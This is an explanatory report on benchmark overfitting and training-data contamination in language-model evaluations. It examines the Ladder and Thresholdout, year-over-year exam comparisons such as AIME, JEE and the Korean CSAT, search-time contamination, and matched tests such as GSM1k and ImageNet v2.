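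Pr(any score is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

The 95% margin grows slowly with the number of models, *k*. On an exam the size of GSM8k, it is 3.7 points for one model, 6.3 for a thousand and 8.1 for a million.

The inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the exam questions. Developers, however, look at the scores of earlier versions before they build the next, and each score reveals a little about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to exploit this on an exam with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many sheets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. Each remaining sheet has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), much faster than the √(log *k*/*n*) for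 models fixed in advance.

This kind of overfitting can happen without bad intentions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, and put half in a held-out set. Following a common procedure, they kept the measurements that were correlated with the label in both halves and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though its true accuracy could be no better than 50%.

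Dwork and colleagues propose a gatekeeper program, Thresholdout, to stop this. It works as follows:

1. The researcher submits a model, and the program compares its score on the training set with its score on the held-out set.
2. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
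4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

A researcher whose models don't overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out questions, so the questions can be reused for a very large number of submissions. In the coin-flip experiment, the program prevented overfitting. The program requires a training set of the same kind as the exam and someone to keep the exam secret.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. It publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The random sheets then reveal little, since few clear the margin. The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, even if contestants base every submission on earlier scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning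 competitions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

Kaggle's contests also show how much overfitting occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. Kaggle withholds the test answers and randomly divides the test into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or parts that were not truly random samples, such as brain recordings from only seven people.

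Image recognition provides similar evidence. When researchers built new test sets for two benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test does so little damage partly because researchers who use it only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

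These results are less reassuring about language models' exam scores, partly because exams are small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against overfitting, and an AIME year has 30 problems. More importantly, Kaggle's contestants never saw the answers and could learn about them only from their scores. A score on 1,000 four-option questions can take only 1,001 values, so it conveys at most about 10 bits, while the full answer key contains 2,000. A contestant would need at least 200 scores to work out the key, whereas a language model can get all of it from one web page in its training data.

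## Testing models on new years of the same exam

If an exam is published after a model's training has ended, the answers can't have been in its training data. Recurring exams provide new questions regularly, at no cost to the researcher. Some researchers compare a model's scores on exams from before and after a certain date, usually its training cutoff, and look for a gap. Others give models a new exam as soon as it comes out and report only that score.

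### MathArena and the 2024 and 2025 competitions

The MathArena project tests models on mathematics competitions within a few hours, or at most a few days, of the event. Its 2025 results cover more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. The project evaluates each model once per competition, with the settings its developer recommends, so nobody tunes the prompts to the questions.

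Balunovic and colleagues looked for overfitting by plotting each model's score on the 2024 AIME against its score on the 2025 AIME. They added a line through the scores of equally ranked human candidates to account for any difference in difficulty between the two exams. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from this line, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, probably because HMMT is less well known and fewer training sets include it.

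An excess of 40 points is too large to be sampling error, since the margin on the difference between two 30-problem exams is about ±20 points. An excess of 10 to 20 points could be sampling error, even when many models share it, because the 2024 AIME may have happened to suit language models. The HMMT result can't rule this out, since a quirk in one year's AIME would not show up in a different competition. Still, contamination would produce this pattern of a large excess on the famous AIME and a small one on the obscure HMMT.

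Balunovic and colleagues use "contamination" broadly, to include choosing models or training settings by their scores on an exam, even though this puts no test questions into the training data. Their result is therefore evidence of overfitting to AIME 2024, but it does not show how much of that overfitting came from models having seen the problems.

Some of the 2025 scores are also suspect, because the models could have trained on the questions. GPT-5 got 95% on the 2025 AIME, the highest score in the paper, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after the exam. MathArena flags models released after an exam on its leaderboard. If a model trained on both years' questions, both of its scores would be inflated and the gap between them would shrink, so the comparison may understate overfitting in the later models.

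A model can have real ability even if its score on an old exam is inflated. OpenAI's o1 solved 82% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. Balunovic and colleagues say their first results, from February 2025, showed that reasoning models' performance on older competitions carried over well to newer ones.

The project has continued into 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists that year's AIME, HMMT and USA Mathematical Olympiad among its tests. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that uses the HMMT set, the MathArena team copied the problems from the official PDF files, corrected the copies by hand and dropped any problem that asked for a proof or a construction, which left 33. Balunovic and colleagues have now released data covering 1,734 items. For a model that finished training in late 2025, the 2026 competitions have replaced the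 2025 ones as the new test year.

### India's engineering entrance exam

JEE Advanced is the entrance exam in physics, chemistry and mathematics for the Indian Institutes of Technology. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested 17 models on the exams from 2019 to 2025, with each question given as an image. It treated 2025 as the held-out year. Students sat that exam in May 2025, and the answers came out on 2 June.

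| Model | Released | 2019–2024 papers | 2025 paper | Year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 84.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sep 2025 | 82.4% | 80.5% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 81.7% | 77.4% | 4.3 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 77.4% | 72.7% | 4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 52.0% | 43.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Sep 2025 | 44.5% | 45.0% | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 40.9% | 37.1% | 3.8 |
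| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 29.5% | 30.6% | −1.1 |
| Random answers | | 8.2% | 9.3% | −1.1 |

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, which anyone can download and run, had the largest gap in Mukherjee and Ghosh's study. Llama 4 Scout, also open, lost nearly four points. These figures contradict Mukherjee and Ghosh's statement that open models stayed stable or improved slightly on the 2025 exam, and their suggestion that the closed models from OpenAI and Google rely more on memory.

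Most of the open models that did stay stable had scored about 30% or less on the older papers, so their scores had little room to fall. Their small gains mean little too, because random answers also scored a point higher on the 2025 set. This happened because questions with several correct options, which are hard to guess, fell from 29% of the older set to 22% of the 2025 set.

The 2025 set also appears to contain only 95 different questions. It has 190 items, but the exam comes in English and Hindi, and the dataset seems to count each language version separately. Half of the items would carry 357 marks under the official marking scheme, which is close to the real exam's total of 360. With 95 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5's score gap between years could be as wide as ±9 points. The paper gives GPT-5's 2025 score as 79.5 ± 1.5, but that range seems to reflect only how much the score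 varied over ten runs on the same questions.

Mukherjee and Ghosh also did not adjust for difficulty. If every question in 2025 were harder by 0.27 on the log-odds scale of item response theory, that alone would lower o3's score by 5.1 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.4, GPT-5's by 3.8 and Llama 4 Maverick's by 6.7, all within about a point and a half of the actual drops. A slightly harder exam could therefore explain most of what these four models lost, without memorization. It would also explain why the largest drop came from a model that scored around 50%, where a change in difficulty affects scores most. But it does not explain everything, because the same shift should have lowered the scores of Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3 by five to seven points, and neither score fell.

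Mukherjee and Ghosh also conclude that the answers had not leaked into training, because Qwen3 VL and Grok 4 Fast came out after the 2025 answers and did no better than earlier models. Grok 4 Fast's result is weak evidence for this. It scored 18% on the 2025 paper but averaged 91% on four typed competitions at MathArena, so it may have had trouble reading the pictures. A model can also have the answers in its training data without remembering them.

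The data are consistent with either slight overfitting or none. But the best models' scores can't have come mostly from memory, since GPT-5, o3 and both Gemini models answered more than 70% of the new questions correctly, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were released before pupils sat the exam.

### Olympiad proofs before and after the cutoff

A final answer is easier to memorize than a full proof. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 proof problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models each wrote one proof per problem, and experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The researchers split each model's results at its stated training cutoff.

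Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 out of 7 on problems from before its cutoff and 1.72 on later ones. Ma and colleagues describe this as a 14.4% advantage on the older problems, dividing the 1.01-point difference by the 7 points available. Relative to its average on the older problems, the model's score fell by 37%. The other two models' scores fell by less.

| Competition | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
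|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific Olympiad (APMO) | −0.93 | −0.53 | 0.93 |
| European Girls' Olympiad (EGMO) | −1.46 | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| International Olympiad (IMO) | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Putnam (US undergraduates) | 0.33 | no later problems | −0.79 |
| US team selection tests | 0.42 | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| US Olympiad (USAMO) | −0.28 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| All problems | 0.44 | 1.01 | 0.40 |

*Average mark before the cutoff minus average mark after it, out of 7.*

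Only 29 of the 145 problems came after Gemini's cutoff of 1 January 2025, and four more complete proofs among them would have closed almost the whole gap. The two groups also come from different competitions. All 36 Putnam problems fall before the cutoff, and the models scored highest on Putnam of the six competitions, which raises the earlier average. Without the Putnam problems, Gemini's gap is 0.80.

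Nearly half of what remains comes from the six EGMO problems of 2025, on which Gemini averaged 1.0. Those problems were probably not unusually hard, since o3 averaged 5.2 on them, better than in any earlier EGMO year, even though they came after its cutoff too. With one proof per problem, a few bad attempts can produce a difference of this size.

The models' different cutoffs make it possible to compare them on problems that only one of them could have seen. Unlike a simple before-and-after split, this comparison does not depend on the two years being equally hard. The December 2024 Putnam took place just before Gemini's stated cutoff in January 2025 and months after the cutoffs of o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini averaged 3.2 on it, o3 3.0 and DeepSeek-R1 3.4. On the 2023 Putnam, which all three could have seen, Gemini averaged 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 2.5. If memory had helped Gemini in 2024, its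 lead over DeepSeek-R1 should have grown, but it disappeared. This evidence is limited because each exam has only 12 problems, and the 2024 exam had little time to enter Gemini's training data before the cutoff.

Ma and colleagues say contamination may be the cause, but that the models could also generalise poorly to new problems. They limit their main analysis to the 29 problems from 2025, which come after all three cutoffs.

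### Korea's university entrance exam on the day of release

About half a million Korean pupils take the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) every November. Its writers spend some 40 days in isolation, without phones or other outside contact. The exam authority published the mathematics questions for the 2026 exam, which is named after the following academic year, at 14:10 on 13 November 2025. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) copied out all 46 questions and began testing models within two hours of publication. They tested 24 models, all released before that day.

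The release date is a stricter test than the training cutoff. These models were released before this exam paper came out, so they could not have trained on it at any stage. In theory, a company could update a model on its servers after an exam comes out, but Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely within hours or days because training on new data takes much longer.

Pyeon and colleagues gave models the questions as text, as pictures or as text with separate diagrams, with instructions in Korean or English. With text only and Korean instructions, GPT-5 Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, got all 46 questions right. Grok 4 missed one, and GPT-5 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B each missed two. At the low end, Llama 4 Maverick got ten right. (The paper describes the scores as shares of the 152 marks, but the published scores for this setting match shares of the 46 questions.) GPT-5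 got a perfect score with English instructions. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about how a model would do on similar questions, since the 95% Wilson interval for 46 out of 46 runs from 92% to 100%.

Eight of the 46 questions came with a diagram or other visual material, which the text-only version left out. GPT-5 Codex answered those correctly as well. Because the exam had been published that afternoon, the model could not have memorized the answers, as it might have with an old exam. The wording must have been enough to work out the answers, or at least to make good guesses.

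These results show that the best models could solve unseen CSAT problems in late 2025. The training data could still have contained similar problems, although Pyeon and colleagues say it did not. Since 2022, the question in each position on the CSAT has had the same format and number of marks, so training aimed at the exam could have helped models on the new one.

A year later, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported a similar test, run by a journalist for *The Korea Times*, on the mathematics and English reading questions of the November 2026 CSAT. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 74 questions correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 right. The free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Jung warns that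 this was not a controlled ranking, because the settings, timing and tool use differed.

OpenAI's models had perfect scores on the 2025 mathematics paper, while ChatGPT got 70% on the 2026 one. Memorization cannot explain this 30-point drop, because the models that took the 2025 paper had not seen it either. The more likely reason is that a free chatbot does less reasoning. In experiments by Pyeon and colleagues, changing only GPT-5's reasoning settings moved its score from 38 right answers to 46. Comparing scores across years is informative only if the same model takes both papers in the same way.

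### Training after the stated cutoff

An exam can be less new than its date suggests for several reasons. Most of them raise the score on the newer exam, which shrinks the gap between years. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears.

The training cutoff is one source of trouble in these tests. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) built a system around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that scored full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad in all five runs. The contest took place in July 2025 and Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, so by the usual reasoning the problems were new to the model.

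Huang argues that this reasoning is too optimistic. Pretraining is so expensive that companies often build several successive models on the same pretrained model, each with its own post-training. Most people take the cutoff to mean the last day the company collected *pretraining* data. Post-training relies on high-quality reasoning problems, and a company can add new ones without misstating the cutoff. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026, seven months after the contest, so Huang says readers should interpret the perfect score with caution.

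The system's working is weak evidence that it did not simply recall the answers. For each part of one problem, the model first wrote several independent solutions, then compared and merged them. On two of the parts, 5 of the 20 first attempts had the wrong sign. Huang suspects that the model added a minus sign because its training data contained so many problems about springs, where the force pulls an object back. A model that had memorised the official solution would be less likely to make that mistake, though it could have memorised the solution imperfectly.

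Old exam problems do end up in post-training data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with the training problems of DAPO, an open-source system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Of the 135 problems, 53 matched the training problems, and two more matched the data used to check progress. Removing all the matches left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but 74 of the 75 later ones. Training a model on this set therefore exposes it to nearly all the 2022 and 2023 problems, whatever its pretraining cutoff.

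The safer rule is to count an exam as new only if it took place after the model's release. Much of the evidence based on models' cutoff dates does not meet this standard. Ma and colleagues count 53 problems as clean for o3 because they appeared after June 2024. But 24 of them date from 2024, and OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, so it had months to add them to post-training. GPT-5's results on the 2025 JEE paper have the same weakness. This problem doesn't affect MathArena's tests of models that already existed or the Korean test in 2025.

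Under the release rule, the cleanest scores for any model arrive some time after its launch, when fewer people are paying attention. Developers who want to publish scores with a new model usually have to use exams that are already public because, as Huang notes, nobody can delay a release until new exams appear.

### New papers with old problems

A new exam can include problems that have appeared before. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 competition problems. With some help from a reader, they found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 on AIME and 1 of the 30 on HMMT. The first AIME problem, for example, resembles a Quora question about which number bases *b* make *b* + 7 a divisor of 9*b* + 7. Most of the other matches are on a mathematics help forum.

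Competition organisers check their problems for originality, and MathArena relies on this, so eight matches out of 30 is a lot. Davis had pointed out a more severe version of this problem in school science tests. Balunovic and colleagues say that the matches are mostly easier problems and do not affect the overall results. They are probably right about strong models. If a model would solve 90% of the eight problems unaided, remembering all of them would add less than three percentage points to its AIME score. For a model that would solve half of them, it would add 13 points, as much as many of the excesses MathArena found between the two years.

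Even these figures are upper limits, because a model that has seen a similar problem with different numbers must still recognise the method and apply it. Whether that counts as memory or as having learned some mathematics depends partly on the definition, since human contestants also prepare by working through old problems.

The search is also limited to the public web, whereas a company's training data may include private collections of practice problems. Nobody knows how many matches a similar search would find for the 2024 papers. If the two years contain about the same share of reused material, it inflates both scores and has little effect on the gap between them, but the score on the new paper still overestimates how well the model would do on original problems.

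### Looking up the answers during the test

A model with web access can search for an exam question while taking the test and find the official answer, a teacher's worked solution or a forum thread. Researchers call this *search-time contamination*. Using an exam released after the model was trained does not prevent it, because the model can look up the answers during the test.

Testing models soon after an exam is published only slightly reduces the risk that they will find the answers online. The Korean team had the correct answers to all 46 questions in its dataset within two hours of publication, but one of the models it tested, Kimi K2 Thinking, then took more than nine hours to finish. Solutions to a popular exam can spread widely in that time, and a model with a search tool could have found them before it reached the last question. In the newspaper's test of the 2026 paper, the reporter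 checked the answers against the official key, so the key was already public. The products used tools differently, so their scores may reflect looked-up answers as well as mathematical ability.

Researchers can avoid this problem by turning search off, which is easy to do through a model's developer interface, and Huang did so for the physics problems. Huang also wanted to test Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google had reported as scoring 87.7% on the same contest. At the time, the model was generally available only in the Gemini app, which did not seem to let users disable search, so outsiders could not check whether it could get that score without searching. People who test models by pasting questions into a chatbot often face the same limitation and seldom report it.

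Other tools raise fewer concerns. MathArena lets models run programs to solve the Project Euler problems, because most of these need a computer. It runs the programs in a closed environment and allows at most 20 runs per problem.

### Scores too high to show a gap

Comparing scores between years can reveal memorisation only if the model would score well below 100% without it. A model that could solve 97% of AIME problems without having memorised them would score only 1.5 points lower on a new paper even if it had memorised half of the old one, and a 30-problem exam can't detect a difference that small.

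The best models have reached this range. Vals AI, which publishes AI test results, has archived its AIME benchmark because the top models are nearly perfect on it, though it notes that scores can differ considerably between the 2024 and 2025 problems. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues expected short-answer competitions to stop distinguishing the best models, possibly as early as 2026. The Korean exam had reached that point for GPT-5 Codex in November 2025.

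If a model gets every question right on an exam paper published that day, its perfect scores on older papers don't overstate its ability on such questions, even if it has memorised all the older ones. Comparing scores across years is still informative for small and cheap models, because they may score lower on new papers.

Proof competitions still left models more room to improve in 2025, but not for long. When MathArena ran six models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5 came first with 38%, below the bronze medal mark. Systems that AI developers announced soon after the contest scored 83%, according to Huang's survey of results. Proof competitions also have few problems (the Olympiad has six) and need expert markers.

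Another response is to collect harder questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes MathArena's Apex set as 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the best models of the time could not solve. Those models scored about 50% on a companion set of 48 easier problems. Both sets leave room for scores to improve. But all of the problems were public by the end of 2025, so a model released in 2026 may have trained on them, and there is no later edition of Apex to compare with.

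Selecting problems because models failed them also distorts the comparison between models. Some of the failures will have been bad luck, so if the same models tried the 12 problems again, they would probably solve a few without having improved. A newer model will benefit in the same way, and part of its apparent progress on Apex will come from how the problems were chosen. To measure progress fairly, a researcher would have to rerun the older models on the same problems, or choose hard problems by something other than the models' mistakes, such as how few human contestants solved them.

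## Newly written matching exams and secret question sets

Researchers can write unseen questions themselves instead of waiting for the next exam. They write a second version of an old benchmark, try to make it equally hard, and give models both. A *matched test* like this can be much longer than a 30-problem competition, and its writers can keep it off the internet. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, because scores will drop on the new test if it is slightly harder, just as they would if the models had overfit to the old one.

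### The second ImageNet test

The best-known example comes from image recognition. In ImageNet's test, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had been scoring programs on the same photographs for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test.

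The pattern across programs suggests that ten years of overfitting did not cause the drop. If researchers had tuned their programs to the old photographs, the newest and highest-scoring programs should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. The drop disappeared when they used only photographs whose labels nearly all their human checkers agreed with.

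Even a careful copy of a test can be more than ten points harder than the original. Researchers therefore need to check whether all models lose about the same amount, as they would on a harder test, or whether some lose much more than others that had similar scores on the original.

### How Scale AI wrote GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this idea to language models. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They studied GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year.

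The matched test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Paid annotators in the United States wrote them without help from chatbots. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that number of steps and a different setting. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit.

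The new problems tended to have larger answers than those in GSM8k, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers. The team removed another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size. In total, the team paid annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem.

### Evidence that the two sets are equally hard

In one of three comparisons of the two sets, Zhang and colleagues paid 19 people to find the odd one out in groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k. The participants succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, close enough to the 20% expected from guessing that the difference could be due to chance. This shows that the problems look alike, but not that they are equally difficult.

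The researchers also gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The participants solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But each average comes from only about 60 solved problems. If the results on the two sets were independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.8 problems, so GSM1k could also be somewhat harder.

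The last comparison used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models trained on text from before GSM8k existed. Neither did much worse on GSM1k, but GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8k and 0.7% of GSM1k, and GPT-NeoX-20B solved about 6% of each. Scores this low cannot show whether one set is a few points harder for a model that solves half the problems.

Pythia-12B, another weak model, scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination, uses the Pythia family as a comparison because its training text dates from before GSM8k circulated widely. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Pythia-12B scored 3.6% on GSM8k and 2.5% on GSM1k. With a different prompt, it scored 4.9% and 3.0%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It is only one of more than 60 models, and lucky guesses matter a lot at such low scores. Still, a model that probably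 never saw GSM8k should not have lost over a third of its score, as it did with the second prompt, on an equally hard test.

### Which models lost points

Each model received five worked examples from GSM8k's training questions, followed by the problem to solve. A program took the last number in the response as the answer. Of the 63 models in the main results, 52 scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and 17 of them dropped by more than sampling error would normally explain. The largest drop was 8 points.

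| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 79.2% | 79.3% | −0.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
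| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | 0.9 |

*A selection from the main results. Drops come from unrounded scores.*

The best evidence of overfitting is that models with similar scores on GSM8k dropped by different amounts on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B were within a point of each other on GSM8k, but Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points on GSM1k and Llama 3 lost 1.1. The same thing happened with Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B. If GSM1k were simply harder, the scores of both models in each pair should have fallen by similar amounts, as scores did on the new ImageNet test.

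This comparison doesn't show what kind of overfitting took place. *Excess Separability* notes that a model might also score lower on GSM1k because it has adapted to GSM8k's conventions, or because GSM1k is harder in some unmatched way, which could hurt some models more than others. To check for unmatched differences, the paper proposes an audit that tests whether a program can tell the two sets apart from superficial features. If the program does no better than chance, the matching worked. People could barely tell the sets apart, but a program might pick up differences they missed.

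Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to show similar signs of overfitting. All six of Microsoft's Phi models lost between 1.1 and 6.3 points. Nine of the ten Mistral models also lost points, but no more than 3.5 each. The margin of error for one model is up to about ±4 points, so most of the Mistral drops would be weak evidence alone. Nine small drops in the same direction are more convincing, but the results are not independent, since the models answered the same questions and probably shared much of their training data.

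The gaps also depend on the prompt. When the prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8k and a different answer format, Phi-3-medium-128k went from a 4.4-point drop to a half-point gain, and Llama 3 8B's drop shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. The drop for an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5, while Math-Shepherd's stayed at about 7. A gap of three or four points under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a particular model, but Math-Shepherd's drop is hard to attribute to the prompt.

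Even the models that overfitted could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the GSM1k problems, none of which it could have seen. Its score was close to that of Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Why the first version reported 13 points

Zhang and colleagues released their paper in May 2024 and revised it that November. The first version reported drops of up to 13 points, and Scale AI's summary page for the paper still gives that figure. The 13-point drop was for Math-Shepherd, which they originally scored at 74.5% on GSM8k and 61.1% on GSM1k.

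The change most likely came from raising the limit on answer length. The first round of tests used the testing software's default setting, which cut off each response after 256 tokens. The team later noticed that some models could not finish their working within that limit and raised it to 1,000. Math-Shepherd's score then rose by 8 points on GSM8k and 14 on GSM1k, which narrowed the gap between them to 7.2 points. The gap for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, one of the Mistral models, shrank from 9.9 points to 2.6.

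The question set also changed, from 1,250 problems to 1,205, but this probably mattered less. Mixtral's GSM1k score rose by 8.6 points, and simply removing 45 problems would have raised it by less than 3, even if Mixtral had got all of them wrong.

The limit on length probably lowered scores more on GSM1k because the models wrote longer solutions to its problems. If so, the two sets still differed in some way after being matched on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Raising the limit removed most of its effect, but longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so they may explain some of the remaining gap.

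### Memory of GSM8k and the size of the drop

To find out whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each open model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test questions. A model generally assigns higher probability to text it trained on. The models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's questions tended to lose more points on GSM1k.

The link is modest, and the paper reports it inconsistently, giving 0.36 both as Spearman's *r*², the share of variation explained, and as the rank correlation itself. The second reading better fits the rest of the analysis, including a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.29, which usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.4. If the correlation is 0.36, the probability of the text accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how models rank by their drops.

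Several models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave GSM8k the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version gave it the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models gave GSM8k a very high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. The models' developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8k questions in it, so a small amount of contamination evidently did not lead to overfitting.

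By contrast, Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, though the model assigned a fairly low probability to GSM8k's problems. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems, even if the problems themselves were never in Math-Shepherd's training data. They also suggest that developers caused overfitting without contamination by collecting training problems similar to GSM8k's, or by choosing the version of a model that scored highest on GSM8k.

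### Why the leading models hardly dropped

The leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k in the main results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may be able to solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones, or that their developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8k out of the training data.

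The GSM1k paper favours ability as the explanation, based on Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a drop. It argues that the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8k out of the training data for its largest model alone. This is reasonable, but the result behind it is fragile. For some models, people also checked the responses by hand to catch correct answers that the program missed because of their format. By that count, Mistral Large scored 89.2% on GSM8k and 87.5% on GSM1k. This 1.7-point drop is within sampling error, but it is also about the size of several drops among other Mistral models.

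A better argument for their view is that remembering the same share of a test produces a smaller drop in a stronger model, as the formula in the first section showed. Yi-6B-Chat solved 36% of GSM1k, so remembering about 12% of GSM8k would be enough to produce its 8-point drop. GPT-4o solved 93%, so remembering the same share would produce a drop of less than one point, which is smaller than the margin of error of about ±2 points.

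GSM1k therefore cannot show whether the leading models' developers were careful to keep GSM8k out of the training data. It does show that these models' high GSM8k scores were not misleading, since they scored about as well on new problems. The developers' care is easier to judge for a mid-range model. Llama 2 70B would have lost about 5 points if it had remembered 12% of GSM8k, but it lost only 0.8.

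The hand-checked results also explain why some models seemed to do better on GSM1k. Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on the new set by the program's count, but the program had missed many of the model's right answers. When people read the responses, Opus scored 95.5% on GSM8k and 95.2% on GSM1k.

### GSM1k since 2024

Scale AI initially kept GSM1k secret but promised to release it later. The final version of the paper set a deadline of June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. The set is now on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Its files appear to date from about March 2025, although the company may have made them public later.

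Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which ranked models on GSM1k with hand-checked answers, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first with 96.6% and the open model Llama 3.1 405B third with 95.6%. When scores are this high, a matched test could reveal only very heavy memorization. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, so it does not cover later reasoning models.

Smaller models still show a gap. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7 points between GSM8k and GSM1k for the SDAR-Chat models. One with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1% on GSM8k and 82.6% on GSM1k. The paper says GSM1k could not have appeared in existing training data. That was fair to say in 2024, but a model trained after GSM1k's release may have seen both sets, and the gap could then understate how much its GSM8k score depends on having seen the questions.

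### Holding back part of a benchmark

Scale AI had to write a matched test because OpenAI had published all of GSM8k, including its test questions. The creator of a new benchmark can avoid this by keeping some of the questions secret from the start. If those questions are chosen at random from the full set, they will be as hard as the published ones apart from sampling error, so nobody has to match them for difficulty.

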